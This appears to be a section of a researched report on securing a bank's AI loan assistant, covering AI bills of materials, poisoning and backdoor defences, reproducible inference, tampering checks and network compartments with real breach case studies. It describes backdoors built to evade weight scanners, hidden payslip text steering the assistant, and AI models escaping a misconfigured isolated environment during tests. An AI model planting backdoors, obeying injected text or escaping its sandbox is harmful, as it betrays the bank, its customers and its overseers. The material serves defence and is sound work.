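A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for an AI system should contain. The list is voluntary and adds to the entries for ordinary software, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the newest list.

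The G7 entries fall into seven groups: the document itself, the system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. For each model, the document should give the producer, the version, a hash and any earlier model it derives from. For each dataset, it should give a hash and the data's origin, including how the producer collected, processed and labelled the data. The author should also sign the document.

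Such a list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular free model, a bank with good lists can search them for that model and everything built on it, including products from suppliers who never mentioned using it. Without these lists, the bank has to ask each supplier and wait for a reply.

A bill of materials can also have large gaps. People who compile one should enter a model file's hash as "unknown" if they cannot access the file, which will often happen when a bank uses a language model over the internet. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group discussed including a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, but left it out. The group also states that a bill of materials is not sufficient by itself, and that organisations need to connect it to tools that track vulnerabilities.

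### Retraining offline

Some systems learn continuously from live data, so a poisoned record can affect decisions almost immediately. A bank can avoid this by retraining its scoring model offline, on a fixed copy of the data and apart from the service customers use. NCSC-NZ similarly recommends that organisations keep outside data on an isolated system and test it before moving it to their own.

For the loan assistant's scoring model, the bank might copy the repayment records each month, store the copy's hash, and look for unusual batches. It would then train a new version and run the old and new models on the same past applications. If the new model approved 300 people whom the old one had rejected, and 280 of them came through the same broker, someone should investigate before release. The bank should also keep the old version so it can revert if needed.

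This comparison is good at catching broad changes, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the past applications.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If the bank can't inspect the training data, it can examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make a model output memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring phrases that could be triggers. It flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

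Another method inspects the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But it found none of 16 backdoors designed to evade it, and these were no less effective. Defences against prompt injection are also vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

Researchers have also made some progress on removing backdoors. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that weakened backdoors in the tested models even though the developers did not know the trigger. A clean scan or a round of this training makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out.

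### A guarantee by majority vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a defence with a mathematical guarantee for classifiers, such as the bank's scoring model. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote. A hash of each record's own contents determines its part, so an attacker who adds or deletes one record cannot move the others and affects only one model.

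Suppose 100 models vote on an application, and 70 favour rejection while 30 favour approval. In the worst case, each inserted or deleted record moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up n<sub>2</sub>, then r changes to the data cannot alter the result as long as

2r < n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>

Here the lead is 40, so inserting or deleting up to 19 records cannot change the decision, whatever the records contain, but 20 could produce a 50–50 tie. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only nine altered records. The guarantee holds only if training on the same part always produces the same model, which requires care with random numbers and the order of the data.

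The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, since the vote is wrong on most images |

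An ordinary model can classify about 95% of these images correctly, though part of the gap comes from the older type of network used here. Training all 50 models took only about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, because each model saw a fiftieth of the data. But every prediction requires running all 50.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each takes labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.02% accurate and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the images. In the bank's data, the label is whether a borrower repaid. This version would suit a bank worried about an insider editing repayment outcomes, but it does not cover an insider who invents borrowers.

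*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger would not cause errors in models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later variant that gives stronger guarantees by using each record to train several models. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is right, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

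None of this is practical for large language models. To guarantee a result against 250 inserted documents, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, so a developer would have to pretrain over 500 separate models. A scoring model is better suited because it may take only seconds to train. If a bank divided the records of 100,000 past borrowers, 5% of whom defaulted, among 100 models, each would be trained on about 1,000 borrowers, including about 50 who defaulted. The bank would have to test whether that is enough data to lend sensibly.

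The bank could also split the data by branch instead of by hash. With 100 branches and the same 70–30 vote, an attacker who controlled every record from 19 branches could not change the decision, provided he could not add records under another branch's name. The models would probably be less accurate if branches have very different customers, but this guarantee may be more useful to a bank that worries about a dishonest branch manager.

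## When can an AI system's results be reproduced?

The voting defence against poisoned data depends on repeatable training. Repeating a language model's answer is also difficult, because the model can answer the same question differently even when every setting is fixed. Engineers now understand why and can prevent it. Prevention slows the model, but the slowdown shrank considerably during 2026. But a bank that rents its model still depends on the supplier for much of what it needs to repeat a decision.

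### One output, one model or one test result

The European Commission's request for "reproducible" outcomes in its White Paper could cover three different aims.

| What someone reproduces | What has to match | Why a regulator would need it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | The decision, and ideally the full text | To investigate why the assistant rejected a particular applicant |
| A trained model | The weights, bit for bit (identical in every binary digit) | To check that the provider used only the training data it declared |
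| A test result | The score, within statistical error | To check the accuracy or robustness that a provider declares |

An independent test can support a reported result without matching it exactly. Suppose a bank reports that its scoring model is 97% accurate on 1,000 past applications. An independent team that tests it on a different 1,000 could get a result 1.5 points higher or lower by chance, so 96% would be consistent with the bank's claim but 92% would not. To repeat the test, the team mainly needs to know how the bank ran it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists practices that help with this, from test design to documentation.

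Whether outputs and trained models can be reproduced also depends on which computer repeats the work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses "determinism" for getting the same result every time on the same machine, and "reproducibility" for getting a bit-for-bit identical result on different hardware. A bank can investigate its own decisions with determinism alone, but an inspector with different equipment needs reproducibility or a tolerance for small differences.

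### Why the same application can get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. If token i has score z<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

P<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "approve", with a score of 2, and "refer", with a score of 1. At T = 1, the assistant approves 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5, 88% of the time. At temperature zero, the software simply takes the highest score. At other temperatures, the bank can repeat the random choices if it records the seed, the number from which the software generates them.

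The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and tracked the probabilities it reported for the next token. They found 36 likely changes across six of the ten providers, a little over one per service per year. The method can detect a single step of extra training and costs about 14 cents a year per service, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services on one large marketplace report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers and looks for inputs on which tiny changes to the model greatly alter what it writes.

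The assistant's sources change too. If the bank revises its lending rules in March, the assistant may reject an application that it approved in February, and both decisions can be correct.

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

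The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to such a large number in the first line has no effect. The second line cancels the large numbers first, so the 0.1 is kept. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the model writes, and all the text after that may differ.

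### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. The researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

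Running a language model rarely involves operations whose order depends on which calculation finishes first. Many engineers had blamed varying results on graphics processors, which they thought ran thousands of calculations at once and added the results in whatever order they finished. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the result was the same every time.

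The actual cause was the number of other requests the server was handling. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. When a batch is small, the software may split each long sum among several parts of the processor to keep them all working. This changes the order of the additions, which can change the rounding. The content of the other requests does not affect the answer. The bank's assistant could therefore word a decision differently at busy and quiet times.

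To fix this, the researchers rewrote the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The team had made little effort to optimise the deterministic software.

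### Cheaper and more reliable determinism

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now have deterministic modes based on this approach. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the model and the workload. Their own system took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast programs and fixes only the few choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, although engineers have to tune it for each workload to get the best speeds. Xin and colleagues also showed that the problem affects more than wording. With SGLang's standard settings, a change in server load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

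A bank may not need determinism for every request. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs it can cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch must then use the slower programs. The paper's alternative generates text at normal speed, checks the requests that need to be deterministic, and redoes any part that fails the check. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs the guarantee, so the bank could limit it by requiring determinism for credit decisions but not for general enquiries.

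A setting labelled "deterministic" may also not give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models produced when the software processed the same text in different ways. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations tested in vLLM and SGLang matched every time. With another, Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. One kind of test compared text the model generated token by token with the same text fed back to it all at once, as an auditor would often do to check a recorded answer. In one SGLang configuration, only 3 of 384 such comparisons matched for either model. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and has a computer-checked proof, but it is slower than the standard modes.

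Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, instead leaves the software unchanged. Repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as five things stayed the same: the type of processor, the exact weights, the way the model was divided among processors, the software versions and the batch size. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. The first four conditions rarely change during use, and recording the fifth takes one number per step. The supplier would have to record the batch size, because a bank that rents the model over the internet cannot see who else is using the server.

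An inspector may not need the same hardware to reproduce a result. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted, bit for bit, what four types of NVIDIA graphics processor would compute for a small language model. Another option is to avoid rounding by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results with this method for a small language model on Apple and AMD processors.

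### Training the same model again

According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry because it helps engineers find out why a training run went wrong. However, the paper reports that one central operation can run up to 37.9% slower in deterministic mode, and it proposes a schedule that recovers part of the lost speed.

Small models can be made reproducible with negligible extra training time. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), researchers trained small medical models twice on the same hardware and found that the hashes of the weights matched. In one model, they replaced the single operation that caused variation. This added about 1% to the training time, compared with 20–30% for the software's general deterministic setting. A bank could do the same with its scoring model and let an inspector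 watch.

Reproducing a language model on other people's hardware is much harder. Donaghy and colleagues built Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, to make this possible. They fixed the order of the training data and of the additions in every sum, and made processors from different manufacturers round in the same way. They published the data, a copy of the model every 100 steps, and hashes that identify its state at each step. An auditor can load a saved copy, repeat the next step on one machine and compare hashes. No single auditor could afford to repeat the whole run, so the team wants many people to check different steps.

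Repeating the training exactly could reveal a backdoor that a developer planted with undisclosed data. Approximate checks might miss it, since 250 documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor. But a change confined to a few training steps would go unnoticed until someone repeated those steps. A perfect match, like a valid signature, also doesn't show that the data was harmless.

Training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it performs worse than that model. Few commercial developers are likely to accept these drawbacks, and most would not want to publish their data either.

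### Catching tampering with a second run

If someone has swapped the model or edited its recorded answers, a trusted second run should disagree with the record. The difficulty is telling tampering from rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, handle this with a tolerance. Their main method requires the seed. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total, so anyone with the seed can recreate the noise. The verifier feeds the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

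δ = (highest total in the trusted run) − (trusted run's total for the recorded token)

If the trusted run picks the recorded token, δ is zero. Suppose the recorded token is "refer", but the trusted run gives "approve" a total of 5.02 and "refer" 5.00. Then δ is 0.02, which could easily be due to rounding. If "refer" had a total of only 1.30, δ would be 3.72, which would be suspicious. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

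Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this could reveal that a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each to save money. With 300 tokens of output, the compressed model scored higher than the original in more than 99.9% of random comparisons. Detecting a milder compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did not test for a planted backdoor, which might change very few answers.

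The method can also wrongly flag honest providers. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their three test models, with different but legitimate software, the average gap was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for the version with 4-bit weights. They left this software out of their main baseline. Including it would have required a tolerance wide enough to let some real tampering pass, but without it, providers who use the software may trigger an alarm. In a check of five public services, two had high scores that probably came largely from an older template for formatting conversations. Detection was much more reliable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

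If a supervisor checks 10,000 honestly produced batches of output, even a 1% false-alarm rate will lead to about 100 needless investigations.

Cankaya prefers exact matching because any tolerance gives a dishonest provider room to hide extra computation or secret messages. A verifier can rerun the computations behind a random sample of the records, and the chance of catching a false record grows with the number of checks. If a provider has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Random checks are much worse at finding a single altered decision. If one loan decision in a million is false, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of including it, so the bank would probably learn of it only through a complaint.

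Both methods require the model's weights, so a bank that uses a closed model would need the supplier or an inspector with access to run these checks. The checks also won't detect an attack that came in through the input. If hidden text in a payslip caused the approval, a faithful second run will process the same text and approve the loan again.

### What the bank needs to keep

To replay one of the loan assistant's decisions, the bank needs more than the application form and the answer.

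| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full input, including the original files and the system prompt | A typed summary of a payslip would omit hidden text |
| The versions of the language model and the scoring model | The supplier or the bank may have replaced either one |
| Software versions and, for an exact match, hardware and batch sizes | They affect the order of additions |
| Settings and the random seed | They determine which token the software picks |
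| The text of every document the assistant retrieved | Lending rules change |
| Every tool call and response, in order, including errors and retries | Customer records change too |

Whether the law requires a bank to log all of this is a separate question. The bank should record the settings it actually sends, not the ones it meant to send. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) found that logs from an experiment listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted the temperature and the models had used the provider's default.

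Saved tool responses let an investigator recreate the situation the assistant faced. If the assistant queries the live customer database instead, a different decision may only mean that the customer has since repaid a debt. But saved responses may not be enough if the assistant makes a new request during the replay. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests and resetting any simulated records the assistant changed in an earlier attempt. Hashes can show that a document has changed, but the investigator needs the document itself to see how.

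The bank must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. Khatchadourian analysed agents that handled simulated faults in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three attempts in 84% of cases, but used its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a faulty record every time but called the tool for alerting a human only once. A loan assistant could likewise reject an applicant twice for the same stated reason, but open another customer's file only one of those times.

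The number of attempts affects these figures. If an agent independently chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three attempts will all give the same answer 73% of the time, but eight will do so only 43% of the time. A supplier that reports high consistency should therefore say how many times it repeated each case.

Records also need structure. In an experiment described in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor received records of 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. It could replay all 44 decisions when the files were organised by stage and linked to one another, but none when the same files were in no particular order.

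The assistant's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) treats an agent's stated reasons as weak evidence because they show only why it claims to have acted. The survey proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions using only the records, then report how often the results match and the reasons for any mismatches.

### Repeatable mistakes and easier attacks

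A perfectly reproducible system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues note that their definition of determinism does not require the output to be correct. A scoring model that unfairly rejected everyone from one postcode would do so in every replay. But reproducibility makes such a fault easier to find, because an investigator can change only the postcode and see whether the decision changes.

Some researchers object to deterministic models more generally. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) claims in its title that "Deterministic Inference Kills" and calls variability the "heartbeat" of artificial cognition. One reasonable concern is that a single fixed answer hides how uncertain the model was. If "approve" has a probability of 51% and "refer" 49%, the assistant will approve every time at temperature zero. An auditor can reveal the uncertainty by running the application with 100 different seeds at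 a normal temperature. Recording each seed makes those runs repeatable too, so the bank can have reproducibility without giving up variation.

Predictability also helps attackers. A fraudster who finds a payslip that works can use it again, and he can learn which words matter by changing one at a time. But random variation is a weak defence, because a fraudster whose payslip fails can try again. Accidental rounding differences offer even less protection. In the Feynman experiment, they changed none of the first 102 tokens, and many loan decisions can be shorter than that.

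The bank could choose a new secret seed for each application and store it. The fraudster could not then predict the random choices, but an auditor could still repeat them. But two identical applicants might get different decisions, which would be hard to justify to the one who was rejected. The bank may therefore do better to turn off random sampling for credit decisions and make probing harder in other ways, such as limiting how often the same person can apply.

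## How do compartments limit the spread of a breach?

The bank can make successful attacks on its loan assistant rarer and easier to investigate, but it should expect one eventually. Compartments limit the damage by restricting what the attacker can reach from the part he controls. They have contained real breaches, but a single password or access token that opens several compartments can undo most of the benefit.

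### Least privilege and separation

The main principles date from 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, listed eight for computers that many people share. One was least privilege, under which the loan assistant's document reader would have no access to the mail server or the customer database, because it needs neither for its job.

Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the same restrictions apply to an attacker who takes over the document reader. Least privilege also shortens investigations. If only two programs can send email to customers, someone investigating a suspicious message has only two programs to examine.

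Another principle, separation of privilege, requires two approvals for one action, as a safe-deposit box requires two keys. The bank could require both the assistant and a clerk to approve a large loan before paying it out, so that deceiving one of them is not enough. A third principle is to deny access unless someone has granted it. If the bank forgets to grant a permission, something stops working and staff soon notice, whereas a permission it forgets to remove can remain for years because everything still works.

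Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a division into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". A bank could not run its assistant that way, because the scoring model has to send its scores somewhere. Compartments in practice need some connections, so their security depends on how many connections there are and who can use them.

### No trust for being inside

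Intruders often start on a machine that holds nothing they want. They look there for a saved password or an open connection, use it to enter another machine, and repeat this until they find something valuable. Security engineers call this lateral movement. Traditional company networks made it easy because they had strong defences against the internet but few checks inside, so machines accepted any request from an internal address.

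Zero-trust design removes that assumption. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, assumes that breaches will happen and that intruders may already be in the network. The organisation separates small groups of resources into segments and checks every connection to them. These checks cover the circumstances of a request as well as its network address, and they continue while the connection is open.

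When the loan assistant requests a customer's record, for example, the database could check that the request comes from the assistant's own account and that the customer has an open application. A request from the bank's cafeteria ordering system would fail, even though it also comes from inside the bank.

These checks do not stop a genuine component from misusing its legitimate access. For example, hidden text in a payslip could make the assistant approve a bad loan even though the assistant's identity and permissions are valid. Dividing the agent itself so that hostile text cannot direct its actions is a separate design problem.

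CISA's guidance is voluntary, but a 2022 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires US federal civilian agencies to isolate their environments, so that an intruder who compromises one application cannot easily move to others. The requirement applies to their IT generally, not just to AI systems.

### The French agency's specification

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, turned these principles into a fairly concrete design for AI in its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024). Four of its 35 recommendations are especially relevant to compartments.

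| Recommendation | What ANSSI advises | What it could mean for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| R12 | Separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own network, machines, storage and accounts | A contractor who fine-tunes the model has no login for the live system |
| R16 | Graphics processors that only the AI system uses | The bank's fraud-analysis software runs on other processors |
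| R28 | One or more zones that isolate the AI system from other business systems | An intruder in the assistant has no direct route to payments |
| R15 | A way to do the work without AI | Clerks can process applications by hand |

These recommendations are not law. ANSSI does not guarantee that they will suit every system, and it asks organisations to have their own IT or security managers approve them first.

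In R12, "deployment" means integrating and testing the system before release, while "production" means the live service. ANSSI wants the three environments kept separate partly because different people usually have access to each. The separation does not always have to be physical. Networks and storage can share equipment if they are at least logically separate.

R16 exists because graphics processors may hold sensitive data in memory while they run a model. Several models can share processors if their data is equally sensitive and they have the same security requirements. Dedicated hardware would still be expensive for a small bank that needs a graphics processor for only an hour a day.

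Other recommendations cover the connections between compartments. Administrators should use dedicated accounts, dedicated workstations and temporary credentials (R10). The organisation should document and approve every connection between the AI system and another business application, then filter, encrypt, authenticate and log the traffic (R26).

ANSSI recommends the fallback in R15 in case the AI system fails or gives inconsistent answers. The fallback is also useful during an attack, because a bank whose clerks can take over is more likely to disconnect a compromised assistant at once than a bank that would have to stop lending.

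Compartments cannot separate data inside a trained model. ANSSI points out that nobody can restrict what a neural network learned in training to particular users, and that users may be able to extract some of it. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant on old customer files, one applicant might obtain details about another, however well the bank had divided its computer network. The bank should therefore keep those files in a database, where it can control who sees each record.

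### Sixty components and one password

Suppose the bank's network has 60 components, such as servers and databases. Without compartments, any component can connect to any other, so an attacker who breaches one can reach all 60.

Now suppose the bank divides them into six compartments of ten. The attacker gets the ten in the first compartment, and has a probability of 0.1 of reaching each of the other five from there. The expected loss is

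10 + 5 × 10 × 0.1 = 15 components

This ignores longer paths, in which the attacker passes through one compartment to reach another. If every pair of compartments independently had a 0.1 chance of being open to the attacker, including those paths would raise the expected loss to about 17, still less than a third of the loss on the undivided network.

But suppose there is also a 0.3 chance that the attacker finds an administrator's password that works everywhere. The expected loss becomes

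0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 15 = 28.5 components

The shared password nearly doubles the expected loss. Stronger isolation between compartments would not help much, because even if the attacker could never cross from one compartment to another without the password, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25. Giving each compartment its own administrator account would bring the expected loss back to 15. The expected loss is also only an average, and with the shared password there is a 30% chance of losing everything.

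The probabilities are invented, and a real bank would struggle to estimate its own. Still, a bank with limited time should look for credentials that open several compartments before it builds more compartments. This is why the separate accounts in R12 matter as much as the separate networks.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Salesloft, an AI supplier, to take data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to potential customers on a company's website. Drift connects to the company's other systems, such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one application use another without a password. Unless the company has added further restrictions, anyone who steals a token can use it until someone revokes it.

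Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores program code. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment of Drift and obtained the tokens for Drift's customers' systems.

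The thefts from Salesforce ran from about 8 to 18 August, according to Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported large amounts of data and searched it for credentials, including passwords and AWS keys, that might let them into the victims' other systems. On 9 August, they also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through another Drift connection. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

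CyberScoop, a security news site, quoted a Google analyst as saying that over 700 organisations were potentially affected. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) later gave a similar figure for organisations that the attackers had actually compromised. Trend Micro reported that the victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The attackers did not have to trick Drift's AI model, so a more robust model would not have stopped them.

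### Which separations would have helped?

Salesloft could have separated its code storage from its cloud more strictly. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept the secrets for its cloud deployments in GitHub, so anyone who took over GitHub could also take over AWS. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into either system. However, Mandiant's final summary supports SpecterOps' explanation, since it describes attackers searching GitHub for secrets and stealing some. These secrets acted like the shared password in the calculation, but they also opened the way to other companies' data.

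Customers could have limited where the tokens worked. The attackers tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses (Okta, *The Salesloft incident*, 2025). Drift had made its address ranges available before the attack, so other customers could have done the same. This restriction would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's own cloud, because those would have come from an approved address. Another option is to bind each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Okta has a commercial interest in recommending such controls, but its experience is good evidence that they can work.

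Some customers were less exposed because they had connected fewer systems or accounts to Drift. Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without linking it directly to Salesforce. In Google Workspace, the attackers could reach only the email accounts that a customer had specifically connected to Drift.

The separation between Drift and Salesloft's main sales product held. Mandiant verified that the two environments were technically separate and found only limited reconnaissance in the main product's environment. Salesforce still disconnected the main product as a precaution. Users of the main product could keep working with data from the last synchronisation and import new contacts from spreadsheet files, the kind of fallback ANSSI recommends. Drift was offline from 5 to 16 September, so companies that relied on it needed another way to answer website visitors.

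A security questionnaire would probably not have revealed the problem. One customer told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed the customer's own questionnaire, and probably those of hundreds of other companies. A bank that connects its loan assistant to an outside service should therefore ask what an attacker could do with that service's tokens, and restrict those tokens itself where it can.

### A breach that stayed small

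Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had contained an earlier attack on its own systems. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder got in during November 2023 with one access token and three service-account credentials, all taken in a breach at Okta the month before. Cloudflare had meant to replace the thousands of credentials exposed in that breach, but missed these four because staff wrongly believed nobody used them.

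The intruder reached Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code. He opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and copied 76 of nearly 12,000 code repositories to a server he controlled inside the company. He tried and failed to get into many other systems, including a console server for a new data centre in São Paulo. One of the four credentials opened an AWS environment that had no access to customer data or Cloudflare's global network. On 23 November, an automated alert warned the security team that the intruder had added an account to an administrator group. The team disabled the account 35 minutes later and removed his remaining access the next day.

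Prince and colleagues attribute the limited damage to access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys for logging in, and compare the design to the bulkheads in a ship. Cloudflare sells zero-trust products, so it has an interest in this explanation. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The intruder repeatedly tried and failed to move further, but it is impossible to know how far he would have got without the internal barriers.

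Even so, responding to the breach was Cloudflare's top priority for over a month. The company could not assume that its barriers had held, so it replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network.

Cloudflare's barriers also did not extend to its suppliers, which is how it could still become a victim of the Drift breach in 2025.

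### What researchers have measured

Individual breaches cannot show how much compartments help on average. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) compared a network before and after microsegmentation, using maps of network connections and possible attack routes. Measures of exposure and of resistance to attackers improved by 60% to 90%. One of the researchers worked at ditno, a network security company.

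Dividing up accounts can be as useful as dividing up networks. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modelled which users could log in to which machines, then split some of that access among separate accounts. Changing 15% of the user-machine links, starting with the most connected machines, cut the share of the network an attacker could reach to nearly a third of its original level. A bank may therefore get much of the benefit by first splitting access to the few servers that everyone uses.

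Both results come from models of networks. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) also cites an experiment that simulated an attack on a network with and without firewalls between its zones. Lateral movement was less successful with the firewalls. None of these studies compares the losses of real companies that divided their networks with the losses of those that did not.

Dube argues that security teams also lack a simple measure of how divided their networks are, and proposes

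S = 1 − (pairs of machines that may connect directly) / (all pairs)

The bank's 60 components form 1,770 pairs. On the undivided network, all of them may connect, so S is 0. With six completely separate compartments of ten, only 270 pairs may connect, so S is about 0.85. Testing 97 randomly chosen pairs is enough to estimate S to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

A supervisor could use this measure to check a bank's claims with little effort. But it counts only direct connections that the network's rules allow. It leaves out longer paths and passwords, so the bank would score 0.85 even if one administrator's password opened all six compartments.

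### Delay, upkeep and old exceptions

Checking connections slows a network down, but perhaps not by much. One study cited by Dube found that microsegmentation added minimal delay and caused no data loss. Staff may notice the delay more, for instance if a developer has to wait two days for permission to connect the assistant to a new database.

Setting up compartments takes more work than running the checks. CISA recommends doing it in phases: choosing what to isolate, identifying what it depends on, setting the rules and then introducing them. Dependencies are easy to miss, and if the bank overlooks the scoring model's connection to the repayment database, its monthly retraining will fail. Separate accounts also give staff more passwords, which they may reuse. Okta describes its address restrictions as a significant effort that included routing all employees' traffic through a company-controlled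 network. It adds that many suppliers of online software do not offer such restrictions.

A misconfigured compartment can be open while everyone believes it is closed. The intruder at Cloudflare was able to try, unsuccessfully, to enter the São Paulo server because the company was not enforcing one of its access rules. In several security tests in 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models' supposedly isolated environment to the internet. The bank should therefore test its barriers from the inside by attempting connections that its rules forbid.

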